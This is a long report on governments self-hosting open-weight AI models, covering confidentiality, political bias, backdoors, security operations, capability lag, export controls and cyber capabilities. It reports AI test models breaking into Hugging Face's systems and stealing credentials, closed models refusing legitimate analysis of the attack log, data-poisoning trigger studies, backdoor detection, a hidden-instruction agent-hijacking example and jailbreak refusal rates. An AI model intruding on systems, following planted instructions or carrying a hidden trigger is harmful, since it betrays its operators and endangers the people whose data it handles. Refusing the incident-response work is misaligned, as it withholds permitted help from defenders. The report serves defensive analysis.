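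Documents stay confidential because Apertus runs in the canton's data centre. Artificialy's earlier tool, which used Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral, could have kept them just as private. The canton preferred Apertus partly because its training data is public. About 100 employees were to test the tool first, and an interview published by the Swiss software company ti&m later described the canton as using Apertus productively. The Canton of Zurich's *Machine Translation*, which draws on trials in two other Swiss offices, concludes that official documents still need human translators.

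### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face had a different reason to run a model locally when OpenAI's test models broke into its systems in July 2026. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process uploads. The models ran their own code on a server, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

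The intrusion left a log of more than 17,000 actions, too many to read by hand. Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the analysis because the log was full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the model as a quantised version. GLM-5.2 helped the staff reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this took hours instead of the usual days. The log contained working credentials, and none of them left the company's systems.

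Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it benefits from this story. Its advice to prepare and test a capable local model before an emergency is still sensible, because an investigator cannot wait for a supplier to make an exception. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published the day before the intrusion began, helps explain why the model was useful. On ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws, GLM-5.2 never refused.

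### Political slant in the weights

Running a model locally lets a ministry keep its documents in-house, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model. If the ministry uses a Chinese model, any political training the developer gave it will still affect the local copy's answers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, has measured how often answers from several Chinese models match misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. Its DeepSeek test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for American models.

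A model's political slant can vary greatly between languages. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the Moonshot model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since evaluating DeepSeek, so the two models' figures are not comparable. A Polish ministry would have to run the questions in Polish, because it cannot safely infer the result from other languages.

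CAISI is not a neutral body. When it published the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", an argument other countries could make about American AI. But CAISI's methods are public, and it has also reported results that favour Chinese models.

A state can remove some of a model's political bias with further training, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. However, a team can only correct bias on the topics it thinks to check, and it may not expect political bias to affect work unrelated to politics.

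### Insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found such an effect in DeepSeek-R1. The security company downloaded the full 671-billion-parameter model and ran it without outside filters. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the client, such as a financial institution in Taiwan, that were irrelevant to how the code should be written. It repeated each combination five times, for 30,250 requests.

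With no such description, 19% of the answers had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests where the client was Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after planning a full answer in its written reasoning. Since CrowdStrike had used only the weights, the refusals must have come from training.

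Another AI model judged whether the code was secure, and it was right in 91% of the 85 cases that a person checked. Random errors by the judge would affect every client about equally, so they could not explain the gap. Its errors could matter if the word "Tibet" influenced its judgments.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek set out to produce insecure code. It thinks political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association carried over into programming. A road agency would rarely see the effect, but an asylum office that handles Uyghur applications might see it often. CrowdStrike advises testing a model in the setting where people will use it, because general benchmarks would not reveal the problem.

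### Hidden triggers

A deliberate backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. Either the developer or an outsider can insert one. Models learn from web pages that almost anyone can write, so an outsider can plant examples in the training data, which is known as data poisoning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many examples an attacker needs to poison a model. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 taught models of every size to write gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, these made up 0.00016% of the training text. People had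 assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and does little harm. The team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model the size of Kimi K3, which has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest one tested. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor, so a state that continues training a base model may weaken one too, but cannot count on it. The text it collects for that training could also be poisoned.

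Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by chance. There are about 140 trillion possible strings of ten letters, and trying them all at a million a second would take four and a half years. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two methods on six models with known backdoors. Feeding each answer back in as the next question exposed a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, and repeating the same prompt did so in 0.83%. Neither method found a trigger in one of the six models.

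Because the ministry has the weights, it can also look inside the model, which a customer of a closed service cannot do:

- **Recovering memorised examples.** A model may remember the poisoned documents it learned from. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced research on a scanner for open-weight models. It tries to make a model repeat those documents, then looks for phrases that set off unusual behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. It may miss triggers that depend on context.
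- **Comparing with a trusted model.** Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a clean model to imitate a suspect's internal calculations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compared the two on 518 groups of other prompts. The groups where the models differed most tended to be close to the hidden behaviour, including political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The method needs a reference model that is itself clean, and most of the suspects had only about 7 billion parameters.
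- **Scanning the weights.** In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a scan found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It found none in 16 models once the attacker had adapted to the scan.

Testing can measure faults that appear in normal use. If a fault appears in none of 3,000 randomly chosen real requests, the ministry can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary requests. That figure does not apply to a trigger phrase that an attacker will choose later and could slip into a taxpayer's letter, so the ministry also has to limit what the model could do if it received one. A translation tool on a disconnected network could mistranslate a document, but it could not send the document to anyone.

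### The operator's duties

A ministry that hosts its own model takes over security work that a provider would otherwise do, including updating the operating system, the chip drivers and the serving software. In 2025, the developers of vLLM, a serving program, fixed a flaw with a severity rating of 10 out of 10 that let attackers run their own code on servers using an optional component. AI is also speeding up the discovery of flaws. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system most servers use, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July, many of them probably found with AI. A disconnected network gives attackers fewer ways to exploit such flaws, but staff have to carry every update in by hand, so the machines may stay unpatched for longer.

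Access control has to cover the model as well as the files. If the tax office fine-tunes a model on confidential cases, the model may repeat parts of them to anyone who can use it. A safer design leaves the cases out of the weights and has the software look up only the files each official is allowed to see. The office also needs logs to catch misuse, but these contain confidential questions and answers, so they need the same protection as the files.

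Security alerts need someone to read them. According to noze, Hugging Face's systems raised alerts during the July intrusion, but nobody connected them or gave them high enough priority at the time. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

Backups matter for the model too. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes ransomware that targets trained models on company networks. A ministry can download a public model again, but it could lose months of its own fine-tuning. Uren reports that a hacker with valid credentials wiped Romania's land registry in July after a failed extortion attempt. The hacker destroyed backups as well, so a ministry should keep at least one copy that no administrator's account can reach.

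### Agents that send data out

An agent with access to email or the web can leak a document even if the model runs locally. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a company under investigation could send the tax office a letter and use a line of white text to instruct the agent to forward an informant's file to an outside address. The agent may mistake this line for a genuine request. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) considers a related danger, in which a backdoor in the model makes it leak data through its tools.

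Models differ widely in how well they resist malicious instructions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, some of these agents sent users' login details to the attacker. GLM-5.2 did much better less than a year later, resisting all 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried through emails, calendar entries and documents. Attacks succeeded more often when an automated system searched for ones tailored to GLM-5.2. It held out longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

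No model resists manipulation well enough to be the only protection for an informant's name. For any agent that reads confidential files, the ministry can block internet access, allow messages only to approved addresses, or require an official to approve each message. These restrictions make the agent less useful, since much of its value comes from acting without supervision.

### Can a ministry do better than a large provider?

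A small ministry is probably worse at everyday security than Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes about five full-time staff, which is half of the ten engineers budgeted for the civil service of 200,000. A large provider spreads this cost over millions of customers and can often fix a flaw before the public hears of it. A major cloud is safer against criminals than a neglected server in a basement.

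Large providers are also bigger targets. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, and a US government review concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. A state can avoid both extremes by having one well-staffed public data centre serve many offices, as Ticino does.

Defenders of foreign clouds reply that contracts and encryption can also deal with the legal risk. A contract can rule out storage, limit which employees have access, and require the provider to challenge foreign demands, but it cannot release the provider from a valid American warrant. Encryption protects stored files better. If only the ministry holds the key, the provider can hand over only scrambled data, and the CLOUD Act creates no power to make the provider decrypt it.

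A model has to work on readable text. Confidential computing, a feature of recent processors and AI chips, limits the exposure by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the chip. The ministry can check remotely that the expected software is running before releasing the decryption key. This makes it much harder for a cloud company's staff to read the tax file. But in 2025, several university teams defeated protections of this kind with cheap devices attached to a server's memory. These attacks need physical access to the server, which the cloud company has.

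Encryption also doesn't stop a provider that cannot read the files from closing the account, whether by its own choice or on its government's orders. For most government work, a foreign cloud is a reasonable compromise if the ministry holds its own encryption keys and keeps a spare copy of the weights elsewhere. The informant's file is safer on the disconnected network if the ministry can pay people to maintain that network properly.

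## How far open models trail, and whether new ones will keep coming

A model on a ministry's own server stays the same while closed models improve. How much this matters depends on how far the model trailed when it came out and on how soon a better open one replaces it.

### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the capability lag with the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first scored as high to when the open weights became public. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 130 days.

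The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models, but its lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. It compared them on its own Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open model so far and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are estimates, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5%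 of the recalculations.

That test is lenient. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had an estimated score of 151.6, between those of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But the plausible range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, so it could also count as level with later models. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

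### Why the measurements differ

The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI's average includes the long waits between open releases, while Raschka's figures are from each open model's release day, when it trails closed models least.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares models on tests from their own era and gives the best result in each era a score of 100. By that method, open models matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind GPT-4o at its release in July 2024, which would mean open models caught up five months earlier.

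Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. These measurements also exclude models that closed developers have not released, so open models trail the best existing models by longer than the measurements show.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test based on photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity.

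A lag also doesn't measure how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that this score matched a closed model's from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already reached 60. On Raschka's scale, an open model had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release.

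### What a lag of a few months costs

A lag in months is easier to judge when converted into a difference in ability. If a measured ability doubles every *d* months, an open model with a lag of *L* months has this share of the frontier's ability:

**share of the frontier = 2^(−L/d)**

If an open model trails the frontier by *L* months and the frontier's ability doubles every *d* months, the frontier is *L/d* doublings ahead. With a six-month lag and a six-month doubling time, the open model has half the frontier's ability.

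The formula works only for quantities that can keep doubling, which rules out exam scores. Researchers often use the time horizon, defined by the evaluation group METR as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that open models trail by 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would put an open model of the time at about 7 hours.

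The table applies Mozilla's doubling time to the other measured lags. It is only a rough guide, because those lags come from general test scores, not task length.

| Measurement | Lag in months | Task length compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2.1 | 77% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3.1 | 68% |
| Epoch AI's average, lenient test | 4 | 60% |
| Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | 5.8 | 48% |
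| Epoch AI's average, strict test | 6 | 47% |

Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than the horizon of closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that the general lag had grown slightly, so a state should not plan on it.

A ministry adds its own delay if it downloads a model that is four months behind the frontier, spends three months adapting and testing it, and then uses it for a year. By the formula, the model can handle tasks 41% as long as the frontier's on its first day in service and 9% as long on its last. Replacing the model every six months instead of once a year would help more than starting with a base model one month closer to the frontier.

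### Which state tasks need the newest model

These percentages matter little for most office work. Once an open model can write a good letter to a taxpayer, a better closed model adds little, and the ministry's copy of the open model will write that letter just as well next year.

The gap matters for tasks that the best models have only just learned to do, such as rewriting an old benefits system over several days or searching very long files. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text. An office that reviews whole court archives would notice the difference, though it could partly compensate with software that finds the relevant pages first.

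Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo rating scale in expert office work, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. K3 was almost level with OpenAI's best model at computer terminal tasks and came first at building web pages. Developers ran most of these tests themselves.

The gap matters most where the state has an opponent, as Leicht argued of cyber defence and legal challenges. A fixed level of ability is not enough when the opponent keeps upgrading.

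### Why companies give weights away

A state can keep any model it has downloaded but cannot make companies publish new ones, so the future supply depends on what companies gain from publishing them.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes several commercial motives for releasing open models. Alibaba gives away Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in new infrastructure. Moonshot's paid service has reportedly tripled its revenue since the company released K3. Nvidia gains from any model that needs more chips. Publishing models can also support a national industry. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had the model's 2026 successor running on the day it came out.

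These motives are fragile because competitors can host an open model without paying to develop it. Umans AI, for example, offered K3 on its first day. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to pay for the next model. Closed developers may also be able to improve their models directly from users' feedback, which a developer doesn't receive when others run its model.

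One response is to publish the weights but restrict their commercial use. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Sharma notes that Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause. K3's requirement doesn't apply to a ministry that runs the model for its own staff, but it might apply to a domestic company that hosts it for the whole public sector, so a government should check before relying on one. Terms can also change between releases. Epoch AI classifies Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted but its successors, K2.5 and K2.6, as unrestricted.

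A developer can also publish its smaller models and sell access to the best one. Alibaba published many Qwen3 models in 2025 but offered Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, only through an API. It did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026.

Meta has shown how quickly a developer can change its release policy. Its Llama models were the most common base for national projects in CNAS's index, but in April 2026 the company released a new model, Muse Spark, only as a service. In an October lecture, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert listed Muse alongside Llama among open-weight models (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*), so the change may not have lasted. A national team that had built on Llama could still use the models it had, but for some months it could not tell whether Meta would release an open successor.

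### China's draft export catalogue

Governments can also stop a release. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology. The AI entries include core large language model technologies, AI chip design, the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, and AI that writes and mutates malicious code.

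The draft treats different ways of supplying a model very differently:

| How a foreign customer gets the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Small model on a device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Possible automatic licence |
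| Large model in a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Simplified procedures |
| Large model installed locally abroad | Can require a licence |

These incentives work against a state that wants control over its AI. A Chinese company can freely sell a foreign ministry an online service, but may need Beijing's permission to install the same model on the ministry's own servers. Z.ai's "sovereign LLM infrastructure" is installed this way, so it may need that permission.

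Models that are already public will stay available, since the exemption covers them and nobody can recall the copies. New ones are less certain, because a model's weights are not public until the developer publishes them, so the exemption does not clearly cover the act of publishing. The draft provides automatic licences for publishing, but China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes them as for "eligible" exports. Officials would decide what is eligible, and they could treat a strong general model as a restricted technology because such models can usually find software vulnerabilities.

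The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says most AI technologies will remain freely exportable. It says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as autonomous malware. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that in July Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The draft is much milder than a ban, and its exemptions suggest that Beijing still wants Chinese models to spread. But it would give officials a procedure for stopping a particular release.

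The public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, including unfinished ones, and must continue until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### The US remote-access rule

A month after the Chinese draft, the United States made it harder for Chinese developers to train new models. They could not freely import the best American chips, so they had been renting them in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using such data centres to get around chip restrictions.

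Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the limit for "significant" computing applies to the total across linked data centres. Centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

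*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s or 330 B200s. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed of the Swiss Apertus run, 750 GPUs would need almost ten months for that, and K3 is much larger than K2.5. A Chinese developer could still rent chips at several unconnected sites and stay below the limit at each, but chips that cannot exchange results quickly are poorly suited to training one large model.

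Cornelißen cites reports by Reuters and The Information, which rely on insiders, that the next models will be late. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and now aims for the end of the year, but the rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot relied heavily on Nvidia chips abroad to develop K3. If it loses all access to foreign computing, the time between its main models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027. Cornelißen also blames closed developers' measures against distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

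If no developer published anything better than K3.1 Pro before July 2027, the lag would reach about ten months. At Mozilla's doubling time, the best open model could then handle tasks 28% as long as those frontier models can handle. This is a pessimistic case, because other developers will probably publish something better in the meantime.

The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Customers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption, so an American cloud company may be able to bring GPUs into Singapore more easily than Singapore's own government can.

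A state that sells spare computing time also has to check who owns its customers. Running a Chinese model for its own officials does not count towards the limit, because no Chinese company is using the chips. The rule is looser than before in one respect, as it formally abolishes most of the 2025 framework that would have rationed chips, including its export category for model weights.

### The comparison with Huawei

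Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, compares Chinese open models with the telecom equipment that Huawei sold worldwide. Chinese state banks lent Huawei's customers the money to buy it, and a Samsung executive said no profit-seeking company could match Huawei's prices. Washington feared spying, but Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of espionage through a Huawei backdoor. In her view, China gained power because customers had to keep returning to it as their supplier.

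Her main example is Ethiopia. In 2006, another Chinese company, ZTE, offered it $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia was left with little bargaining power and had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Removing Chinese equipment was also expensive for the United States, where the approved costs for rural networks grew to $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished after six years.

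Sharma accepts that the comparison fails for the weights, which a state can copy and keep, but thinks it holds for everything around them, including chips, cloud services, finance and training for engineers. Huawei, for instance, opened a cloud region in Egypt, launched an Arabic language model with it, and has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan. A country that relies on Chinese models depends on the next release, and she warns that the country's fine-tuned models, software and staff skills could build up around one model family until switching becomes too expensive.

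### What it costs to switch

For now, switching base models is cheap. Suppose a state has adapted a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 100 billion tokens of national text and wants to move to an American base. It can reuse its text collection, example answers and tests, but it has to extend the new tokenizer, train the new model and check that model's safeguards. The computing would cost about $120,000 at the Korean rental price, and five engineers for three months would cost about $190,000.

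Adapting the applications built on the model could easily cost more, because each has instructions written for the old model. If the state has 100 applications and one engineer needs two weeks to adjust and retest each, that adds about $650,000. The total is still under $1 million, and the state can keep using the old model throughout, whereas Ethiopia could not have copied its telephone network and kept the old one running while it built another.

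National teams have already made such moves, including AI Singapore and the Emirati university behind K2 Think. Sharma herself uses the term "a shopper" for a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter.

Switching to another model would cost more if the state had thousands of applications, or agents tied to one company's tools. It would cost even more if the state had bought its models, chips and cloud from one supplier. Sharma reports that engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, so the model alone does not make a state dependent on one supplier. A state that wants to remain able to switch should avoid buying all three from the same supplier and should regularly test its main applications on a second base model.

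Building on both American and Chinese open models, as Southeast Asian projects do, is a good hedge against one company closing its models or one government blocking them, but it is not sufficient. The best American open model was almost three months behind the best Chinese one in December 2026, so if a state had to switch from the Chinese model to the American one, the longest tasks its model could handle would be about 30% shorter. Using both also doesn't help with access to chips, and it fails if American and Chinese developers stop releasing open models at the same time. They might, since both face the same commercial pressure and both governments worry about misuse.

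### Suppliers outside China

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and seven of those eight came from Chinese companies. In Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases, every entry for 2026 is a Chinese model.

Amazon's Ergo, which came out after Lambert's lecture, is the strongest alternative. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 550 gigabytes, so it would fit on a server with eight B200s, which has too little memory for K3. Sharma wrote in September that almost nobody in America was offering open models worth adopting together with affordable computing and finance. Ergo is such a model, but a state cannot tell from one release whether Amazon will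 publish a successor.

OpenAI and Google release open models that are much weaker than their best closed ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. That difference is slightly larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Google released Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, in April 2026 but keeps its Gemini models closed. Models of this size are enough for a ministry that mostly needs summaries and translations.

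Nvidia may be the most dependable of the American suppliers, because free models help sell its chips. Lambert notes that Nvidia also publishes much but not all of the training data for its Nemotron models. A state that builds on Nemotron becomes less dependent on China but gains no protection from an American chip embargo.

Mistral is the main European company that publishes weights, but it appears in Lambert's timeline only twice, both times in 2023. European governments could influence Mistral as customers and regulators more easily than they could influence Amazon or Alibaba, but they would probably have to sign long contracts to get that influence.

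Public and non-profit laboratories have no cloud service or chips to sell. Ai2, an American research institute, publishes its OLMo models with their data and code, and the Swiss team does the same with Apertus. These models trail the Chinese ones, but if a laboratory stops work, another country's engineers can retrain its models from the published materials.

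## What released weights add to the capabilities of attackers

Attackers can download a new open model the same day a ministry can. How much it helps them depends mainly on the tools already available to them and how good their targets' defences are.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Suppose a criminal subscribes to a closed model and asks it, over several days, for help breaking into a hospital's network. The provider has several chances to stop this. The model may refuse, or a separate program that screens requests and answers may block any that look like part of an attack. If the criminal spreads the work over many conversations, the provider may connect them through monitoring, and it can close the account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and uses more context when monitoring them.

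A provider can also repair a safeguard after someone defeats it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Every customer gets such improvements at once, and the provider can withdraw the model in an emergency.

These protections sometimes fail. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, says that AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it examined. But it also reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Even a safeguard that eventually fails slows the attacker and creates a risk of discovery.

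AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses most of these options. Users can also cheaply remove the refusals trained into the weights. The developer can forbid misuse in the licence but can rarely enforce the ban. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that China's military used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited this.

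Other companies may still be able to stop an attacker who uses a very large model. Kimi K3 needs at least eight B300 GPUs, which cost about $87 an hour to rent in late November 2026. An attacker without such machines has to go through a company that hosts the model or rents out GPUs. A host can filter requests and ban customers, but a company that only rents out GPUs normally doesn't look at what its customers run on them. An attacker can run smaller models without going through either kind of company.

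### The lag in hacking ability

AISI's July 2026 study measured how far two open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking weak cryptography. The easiest tasks suited a data analyst who knew little about security, and the eight hardest required more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

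The researchers also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

That range makes DeepSeek V4 Pro look more capable than it is. In the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much cheaper, though, at an estimated $1.19 for a full-length run, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for either Opus model.

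AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the most out of each one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in capability AISI had ever seen. The open models were still matching closed models from before those jumps, so the results do not show how quickly open models will make a similar one.

### Kimi K3 in July

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, a few days before its weights were due out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build an attack. It earns points for each stage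 it completes, the most serious being arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the closed models' ExploitBench average, and The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 failed to reach code execution. Small differences in these scores mean little. NIST had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. The difference in code execution is far too large to be noise, and it matters more than the scores because an attack that only crashes a browser is much less useful to a criminal than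 one that takes over the computer.

K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, a simulated network, in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six and seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The Last Ones has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alerts, and contains an attack route that its designers built in.

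K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but an ordinary customer cannot do that. For a criminal, the practical difference between K3 and a closed model was therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

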